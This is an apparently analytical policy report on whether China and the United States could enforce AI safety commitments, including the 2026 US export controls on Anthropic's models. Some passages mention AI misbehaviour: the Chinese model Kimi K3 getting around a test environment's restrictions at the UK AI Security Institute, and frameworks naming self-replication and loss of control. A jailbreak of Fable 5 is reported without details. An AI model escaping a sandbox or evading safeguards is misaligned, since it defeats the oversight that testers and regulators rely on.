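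Censorship is unusually easy to supervise, however. An official can ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square and read the answer without knowing anything about machine learning. The same study found that several Chinese models gave up dangerous information more readily in English than in Chinese when users tried to trick them. It warned that Alibaba's older Qwen models and DeepSeek's models could help people make explosives, poisons and chemical weapons. The most likely explanation is that companies worked hardest on what the regulator tested, which was mainly political content in Chinese.

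Supporters of this view can reply that the state could learn to test for risks other than prohibited content. China has strong technical universities and state-backed laboratories, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of frontier AI risks in July 2025. If Xi made such testing a priority, the CAC could borrow researchers from these institutions and require companies to let them in. This is plausible, but Beijing would still have to build such a system, because the registration system it runs today was designed to control what the public reads.

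### What this view predicts for the sample commitments

An **incident notice** should be easy for Beijing to impose. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The CAC could extend those rules to AI systems that escape their operators' control. The government has also punished a frontier firm, Alibaba, for failing to report promptly. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The company did not promptly tell China's industry ministry as well, so the ministry suspended a partnership with its cloud business for six months. The penalty gave Alibaba more reason to report the next flaw, but it also suggests that Beijing wants to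 keep such information within China, and an incident notice would require Beijing to share some of it with Washington.

China could base a **pre-release hold** on its registration system, which already prevents companies from offering a new chatbot to the public until officials have examined it. The CAC could add thirty days of safety tests to that procedure. Open weights would need a different rule. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua report on the October draft, says that companies releasing controlled AI technology as open source would automatically receive a licence almost as soon as they applied. The ministry could create a hold by delaying that licence, but it would have to act before publication because the draft exempts technology that is already public. Models that companies keep on their own servers and offer to foreigners online would need another rule, since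 the draft does not count online access as an export.

On this view, Beijing could impose the thirty-day hold within weeks, and no company could challenge it in court on free speech grounds. Using the thirty days well would be harder. If officials spent them checking a model's answers about Taiwan, China would technically comply with the agreement without making anyone safer.

Under a **training cap**, Beijing could punish open refusal more easily than it could detect cheating. If the leadership told Alibaba and DeepSeek to stop all training above a certain size, this view predicts that they would stop, at least in China. The state owns the companies that run most of the electricity grid, and local officials approve large data centres, so a company that refused could lose its power supply. But a cap allows training below the limit, and companies would gain from reporting slightly less computing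 than they had used or from splitting one large run into several. Beijing would need its own inspectors to detect this, and it would also have to check the data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Foreign inspections would raise fewer legal problems in China than in the United States. If the leadership has decided to let inspectors in, a Chinese company has no practical way to insist on a warrant or demand compensation for exposed trade secrets. International chemical weapons inspectors have visited Chinese plants since 1997. American officials' access to a DeepSeek data centre would depend on Xi's willingness to admit them, and DeepSeek's objections would matter little.

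## The view that Beijing's control is partial

Beijing halted Ant's share sale within days and made Meta give up Manus. Both times, senior officials targeted one company and could see at once whether it had obeyed. An AI agreement would depend on ordinary officials checking several companies for years, even when Xi had more urgent business. Those who doubt Beijing's control accept that it can ruin any company it picks out, but they cite evidence that companies and local officials have often ignored central rules when no senior leader was watching.

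### Fragmented authority

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of how the government decided on oil projects, dams and other energy investments. They found that power below the top leaders was split among separate bodies. A province has the same bureaucratic rank as a ministry, and bodies of equal rank cannot issue binding orders to each other. A ministry that wanted something from a province had to bargain for it or persuade a more senior leader to step in. David Lampton found similar bargaining when he studied how officials carried out policies. In 1992 he and Lieberthal edited a volume on this model, known as fragmented authoritarianism.

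The provincial cyberspace office that handles DeepSeek's paperwork takes guidance from the CAC in Beijing, but it belongs to Zhejiang province, whose leaders have more say over its budget and its staff's careers. If the CAC wanted a strict inspection and the province wanted the company to succeed, the office would have reason to go slowly.

The early studies can't settle how China works in 2026, because they dealt mostly with economic projects in the 1980s and Xi has since moved many decisions into party commissions that he or his allies lead. More recent research measures what local officials do. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), by Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang, compares factories on either side of the stations that measure river pollution. A station picks up waste only from factories upstream, and the paper found that local officials enforced the rules more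 strictly there, where Beijing could see the results. Polluting factories just upstream discharged over 57 percent less organic pollution than those just downstream, and the gap appeared only after Beijing tied officials' promotion to the readings.

Michael Greenstone and colleagues found a related problem in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). When Beijing replaced air quality readings that local staff could alter with automatic ones, the reported level of one major pollutant rose by 35 percent almost at once, because the earlier readings had been too low. Central control improved a great deal once Beijing had its own instruments, so these studies support both sides to some extent. However, Beijing has no equivalent instrument for monitoring an AI training run.

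Ministries also compete over AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry led until about 2020, the CAC dominated after that, and the NDRC, the economic planner, gained ground from 2022. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks stalled. The US sent some of its most technical people, while China's team came mainly from foreign affairs.

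In 2026 several Chinese bodies were working on open weights, without an obvious common position. In May legal experts proposed a tiered system that would keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. That summer NDRC officials joined the commerce ministry's talks with companies about restricting foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The October draft from the commerce and science ministries would instead give open-source releases a nearly automatic licence. Ministries in every country, including the United States, disagree before a decision. It would be more worrying for an agreement if they still disagreed afterwards, with one ministry enforcing a pre-release hold while another rewarded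 companies for fast releases.

### Local governments and the companies they fund

Local officials have a direct interest in AI companies. After the national AI plan of 2017, cities and provinces competed to become AI centres and offered companies generous subsidies, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Liaoning, a province better known for heavy industry, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. State investors from three cities hold stakes in Zhipu.

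A regulator can end up protecting the company it oversees, as Zhejiang did with DeepSeek. In 2025 provincial authorities were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. The province was exercising a lot of control, but it was doing so to keep a valuable company intact. Officials with that aim may not want to report DeepSeek to Beijing for exceeding a training limit.

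The most worrying precedent for an incident notice comes from public health. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide them. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials told hospitals to get their approval before reporting cases, the *New York Times* reported in March 2020. They did so even though Beijing had a reporting rule and the software to support it, and had strong reasons to want the information. If an AI company lost control of a model, a city that had invested in the company would put similar pressure on it. The report would have to reach Beijing before anyone could decide whether to forward it to Washington.

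This argument is weaker for the best-known laboratories, because China has perhaps ten frontier firms and the CAC can contact them all directly, without going through provincial governments. Protection by local officials would matter more for the hundreds of data centres, cloud companies and chip resellers that might help a company hide a large training run.

### Loose and strict periods

Beijing's priorities also change. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles, with leaders loosening the rules to encourage growth when they think China is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and reasserting control when they feel strong.

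| Period | Leaders' view of China's position | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in fields such as facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 and a property crisis | Softer rules for generative AI; a national AI law postponed |
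| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1, but with a weak economy | Mixed |

The rules on generative AI show how quickly regulators' attitudes can change. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required companies to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. After scholars objected publicly and companies lobbied in private, the CAC dropped or softened much of this in the version it published that July. Approvals then sped up, and companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, compared with 64 in 2023.

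In its 2025 account, Carnegie called the latest period a crossroads because confidence and growth were pulling in opposite directions for the first time. In 2026 Beijing became much stricter, but mainly about keeping Chinese AI in China. Besides the Manus order, the travel limits and the October registration duty, The Straits Times reports new rules in June on overseas deals involving Chinese technology, and investigations into start-ups that had moved abroad. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence.

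None of these measures makes a company train a smaller model or release it later, and policy on model size and release timing has stayed fairly loose. A Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 only that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November officials spoke of legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and of safety standards covering development and deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, gives no text or starting date for them.

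So the strictness of 2026 doesn't show that Beijing is ready to restrain its own laboratories. A training cap would slow China's growth and perhaps weaken its position against the United States, and concerns about both have led its leaders to relax the rules before. If they signed a cap when they felt confident, local officials might well stop enforcing it after a bad year, without anyone repealing it. American policy also changes, as Biden's short-lived reporting rule showed, but Trump had to rescind that order publicly.

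### What the required tests measure

A government can also enforce a rule strictly and still miss the danger that an agreement is meant to address. The standard behind China's registration tests, TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five groups, which cover political and social content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to people's legal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it contains no test for any of these abilities and no score that a model must reach.

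Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". For example, an AI safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry includes a category for sensitive politics, covering territory, history and major national policies. The Carnegie Endowment likewise reports that the CAC's audit teams concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a broader state-led project would address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Checking for these defects is very different from testing whether a model can break into a power company's computer systems.

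Chinese regulators know about the larger risks. Since 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September under the CAC's guidance. The first version already mentioned future systems that might acquire resources, replicate themselves and compete with humans for control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. It also includes safety guidelines for research and development, which the registration rules don't cover.

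Companies do not have to follow TC260's framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in a television interview that it is a guide and not a mandatory law, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators can still measure companies against it, which gives companies some reason to comply. This is reasonable, since Chinese officials often hint at what they want instead of ordering it. However, TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the framework, so a company accused of ignoring the safety guidelines could cite the same document in its defence.

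The CAC and other agencies went further in May 2026 with guidelines on AI agents. AsiaOne reports that the guidelines name loss of control as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Three months later Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese officials may have run similar tests in private, but the published registration procedure would not have required them to look for this behaviour.

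### Training, open weights and rented computers

The registration rules do not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. That gap matters more each year, because laboratories now use their best models to write code and run experiments before anyone outside sees them. The rules also do not require companies to report training runs that exceed a set amount of computing. To enforce a training cap, Beijing would therefore need a new reporting requirement as well as inspectors.

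Beijing's control over open weights depends on acting before they are published. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, and that it must have judged the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. Webster thinks it has not decided how much risk would be too much. Open release has won Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and it suits a country short of chips because other people supply the computers that run the models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict releases, since China's internet controls would probably catch anyone who used a model to mobilise people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

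Once a company has published a model, Beijing can only punish the company and tell people in China not to use the model, so a thirty-day hold on publication would have to work every time. The hold would also not cover the capable Chinese models that are already public, which other developers can keep improving.

Beijing also has less control over models that Chinese companies train abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying data to train a model on rented servers there. That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, while DeepSeek still trained in China. Beijing has power over the Chinese company, as it showed with Manus, but it can't cut off a foreign data centre's electricity or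 inspect its machines without the host country's help. It could order Alibaba to declare its foreign training runs, but would have to rely on the company's own account of their size.

### The banned refrigerant

China has already signed a treaty that required it to control private companies, and scientists later measured how well it did so. The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once used in refrigerators and to make insulating foam, and China officially stopped making it in 2007. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although official production was close to zero.

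Researchers traced much of the source using readings from two monitoring stations outside China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels there jumped whenever the wind had crossed certain parts of mainland China. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) combined these readings with models of how air moves. It estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around the industrial provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

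The most likely cause was foam makers using CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternatives. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using it. Beijing sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies that summer. They found two illegal producers and seized about 30 tonnes of the gas, a tiny fraction of what the foreign stations had detected. A Chinese court later convicted one foam company that had bought about 850 tonnes.

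CFC-11 emissions from eastern China did fall, though. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, a 2021 paper by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, reported that they had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes a year below the level of 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the illegal production began. Emissions of related chemicals had started to fall one or two years earlier, which suggests that factories were already cutting production in 2017 and 2018. The general anti-pollution campaign of those years, in which Beijing sent its own inspection teams into the provinces, may therefore have caused part of the drop.

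Those who trust Beijing's control can point out that a scattered and secretive trade had largely stopped within about a year of the first *Nature* paper, and that policing a handful of famous AI laboratories should be easier than policing small foam factories. Sceptics can reply that the trade had gone on for about five years under a total ban, in a field where Beijing had nothing to gain from cheating. This looks like involuntary defection, since the central government probably did not know how much gas its factories were making, and even its own crackdown found very little of it.

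I find the sceptics' reading more relevant to AI, because the recovery depended on outsiders who could measure the breach from abroad. Some of the damage was also permanent. Park and colleagues estimated that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before the illegal production, which will leak out over decades.

### The dispute over training on American models' answers

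Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether Beijing can't control its companies or doesn't want to. The main AI dispute of 2026 was about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for building competing models.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies sent millions of requests, often through a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where the requests came from. The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness",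 a weaker charge than saying Beijing had ordered it.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025. The agencies' dates may just be imprecise. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

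China's commerce ministry responded the next day. It called distillation a normal and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese regulators had responded similarly in private in July, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

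This response suggests unwillingness. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although it does not tell companies to distil American models in particular. Distillation also benefits the armed forces. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers were training systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

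Beijing might struggle to close every transfer station, but it could order six well-known companies to stop using them. In September the CAC was reportedly investigating two of the six for a closely related practice, passing Chinese users' queries to Claude, which sent the data out of China.

The dispute is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has lost control of its companies. Nor is it evidence of a broken promise, because China had not made one. It does show how Beijing behaves when a practice helps Chinese industry and Washington complains about it. If a future agreement banned distillation and the practice continued, Beijing could blame the resellers, and American officials would struggle to prove it was lying.

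### A commitment backed by Xi

Supporters of the opposing view have a good reply to most of this. The failures above happened under ordinary regulation, which competes with everything else a local official has to do. Officials would treat a promise that Xi had made in person to an American president differently. In *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li described how local officials carried out the policies that their superiors measured and tied to their careers, even unpopular ones, and neglected many of the others. Xi could have AI safety measured and tied to careers in the same way, and he has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control.

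The pollution campaign suggests how Xi might enforce rules on AI firms. Beijing sent central inspection teams that did not answer to the provinces, so local officials could no longer control what information reached the capital. A similar team for AI would need perhaps a few dozen engineers, because there are so few frontier firms. It would largely stop local officials from protecting firms, and ministries would have little room to resist once Xi had decided.

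Beijing has made a promise of this kind before. In December 2018 Xi told Trump in Buenos Aires that China would control all variants of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Chinese chemists had been evading earlier bans by slightly altering the molecule. The new rule took effect on 1 May 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. But the trade that Washington cared about continued, because Chinese companies went on selling the chemicals from which fentanyl is made, many of them still legal, and Mexican criminal groups turned these into the drug.

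AI companies could get around a training cap in a similar way. A cap limits the computing power used in a training run, but distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's abilities with much less computing power. A Chinese laboratory could stay under the limit, pass every inspection and keep closing the gap with the models it distilled. Xi could use his authority to make companies obey the cap as written, but the negotiators would have to account for distillation when writing it.

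## What happened when Washington restricted AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made an American company withdraw its two most capable models from every customer in the world. The government had no new statute, and the company obeyed within hours. This is the best evidence yet of what a president can do without Congress. But the order rested on a doubtful reading of export law, and no court ruled on it.

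| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners' access; Anthropic switches both models off |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
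| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly approves a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes its voluntary framework |

### The June executive order

The administration began work on the order after Anthropic announced in April that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Trump's order called for the voluntary framework described earlier. A clause quoted by the Center for American Progress specified that nothing in that section of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

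The Center sees a stark contradiction between this clause and what the government did ten days later. Legally, though, the clause limits only what officials may do under one section of the order. It does not affect the powers Congress gave the Commerce Department in ECRA, the export control law.

### The letter to Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards. When a user asks Fable about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a different model answers, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending software. The programme had about 200 member firms in June.

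Anthropic received the "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company disagreed with the decision but complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

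Americans lost access because of a gap in Anthropic's records. Lutnick had not ordered the company to cut them off, and he could hardly have done so under export law. Companies may close that gap themselves. Shortly before Fable returned, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the model might come back with identity checks. With such checks, a similar letter would affect only foreign users.

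### Two accounts of the reason

Rozenshtein presents both the company's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

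The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's finding, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that were already known. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that several weaker models had found the same flaws when the company tested them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

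Anthropic and the government agree that Amazon reported a jailbreak and that Anthropic kept Fable on sale, but they disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic has published its comparisons, while the government has not published its evidence. The public record therefore favours Anthropic on this point, though the company was judging its own product.

The government's motives are less clear. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Officials may still have believed what they said about the risk. But as Just Security pointed out, the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what a company must do about it.

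### The letter's legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited one provision of ECRA and one of the EAR, the regulations issued under that act.

The first, **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One example in the statute is informing a person that a licence is required, which supports Lutnick's use of a letter. But the provision applies to technologies that federal agencies have identified through a joint process that includes public comment, and a company could reasonably question whether the agencies had done that for models that were three days old.

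The second, **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)**, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks this concern had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities in cyberattacks. However, Lutnick's letter also covered customers in countries such as Canada and Japan, and the firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a customer from another country. That is a sensible reason for a broad rule, but the regulation concerns particular countries and uses.

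Lutnick also had to treat the models as items subject to the EAR. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the department had classed a model as a whole as controlled technology, as distinct from the weights or code behind it. The letter also did not name any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the EAR's definition of technology requires one. A Biden-era rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

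Even if the models are controlled, a licence is needed only for an export. The letter covered "sending or taking" a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. As described earlier, the department's own opinions and its 2016 rule treat remote access as neither an export nor a release. Harvard Law Review adds that the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and that a user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay accepts, however, that access probably is a release when a foreign employee of Anthropic works directly with the weights.

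Rozenshtein was more generous to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible". He wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and was comparing the order with the Pentagon's blacklisting, which he considered legally dubious. His most promising argument for the government was that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. The Harvard essay counters that Lutnick's letter named the two models but not their answers. Answers to questions nobody has asked yet are at most potential access, which the department has said is not a release.

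The two agree in part. Rozenshtein also doubted that ordinary remote use is an export, and thought the government would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. Now that the letter is public, the Harvard essay's doubts look stronger. The part of Lutnick's letter that shut the models down worldwide had the weakest legal support. A narrower letter about foreign staff with access to the weights would probably have survived in court.

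### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

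Such a case is harder to bring than most lawsuits against a federal agency because ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agencies. A company therefore has to show that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored foreign access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The court never decided that question. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the case because the order no longer applied. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway when a measure is too brief to challenge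 in time and the government may well repeat it.

The next company to receive a letter will know little more about its chances in court than Anthropic did. That uncertainty may lead companies to negotiate, but it would be a poor basis for a US promise to Beijing, because a single lawsuit could end it.

### How the controls ended

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained under export control. The exemption, as quoted by Reddie, expressly included deemed exports, so the department had not given up its view that using a model can be a deemed export.

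On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that the department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

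The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign technical staff to help them.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary testing standard.

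The promise of early access resembles a pre-release hold, and the promise to report jailbreaks resembles an incident notice. Neither goes as far as the sample commitment. Anthropic did not agree to wait a set number of days before a release or to report within a fixed time. Its published text doesn't mention a penalty, although the government could send another letter. Even so, in eighteen days the government had obtained promises that it had no clear power to demand. In his letter of 30 June, seen by Reuters, Lutnick presented the end of the restrictions as a result of Anthropic's commitments, according to DW.

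The episode also showed that any duty to report would be hard to apply in practice, because developers and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In June, the US government and an American company could not agree on a single case. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. Washington and Beijing would need something similar for their incident channel.

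### OpenAI's limited release and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said publicly that the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" on social media. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

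The delay lasted about twelve days, and there is no public sign that OpenAI received its own letter. The Center is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, since the request came while Fable was still offline, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with an administration that was a customer and was still writing the rules for future releases. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

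This is closer to a pre-release hold than anything the government did to Anthropic. Officials saw the model first, and a limited group used it while everyone else waited. With Anthropic, the government acted after the public had the model. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter would have come three days too late. Neither company released its model as open weights, so the government has not yet tested whether it could stop a company from doing so.

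Axios reported that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and pressed the administration to write down a procedure. Anthropic also asked for a statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In Putnam's terms, two of the most important domestic players seemed to have come to prefer a regular testing duty to the unpredictable one they already faced. If so, the events of June made a pre-release hold easier to agree at home, whatever their effect on the companies' trust in the administration.

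The administration finished a framework in August that should have supplied the procedure, but nobody outside the administration has been able to read it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. The Center concedes that the government may have had legitimate reasons to act against Mythos, but it objects to a system in which a president could secretly decide who gets a powerful model first. For instance, officials could approve early access for one political party before an election and refuse it to the other.

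### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already shown it would defy the government when it thought it had to. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its models since 2024. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted the company to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

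The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the military. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

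Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. It won most of its California case on 27 August. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. It also found that the designation did not meet the statute's terms. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

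In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation of Anthropic under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict in order to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government, finding that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

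Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it still kept its two restrictions. The Pentagon therefore hurt the company badly without binding it. The June letter did bind Anthropic, at least for eighteen days, partly because violating export law can mean prison, while the Pentagon could only take away business. Anthropic's own views may also have mattered. It believed the government should be able to block unsafe models and objected mainly to how officials had gone about it. A company that opposed any such power might have sued on the first evening.

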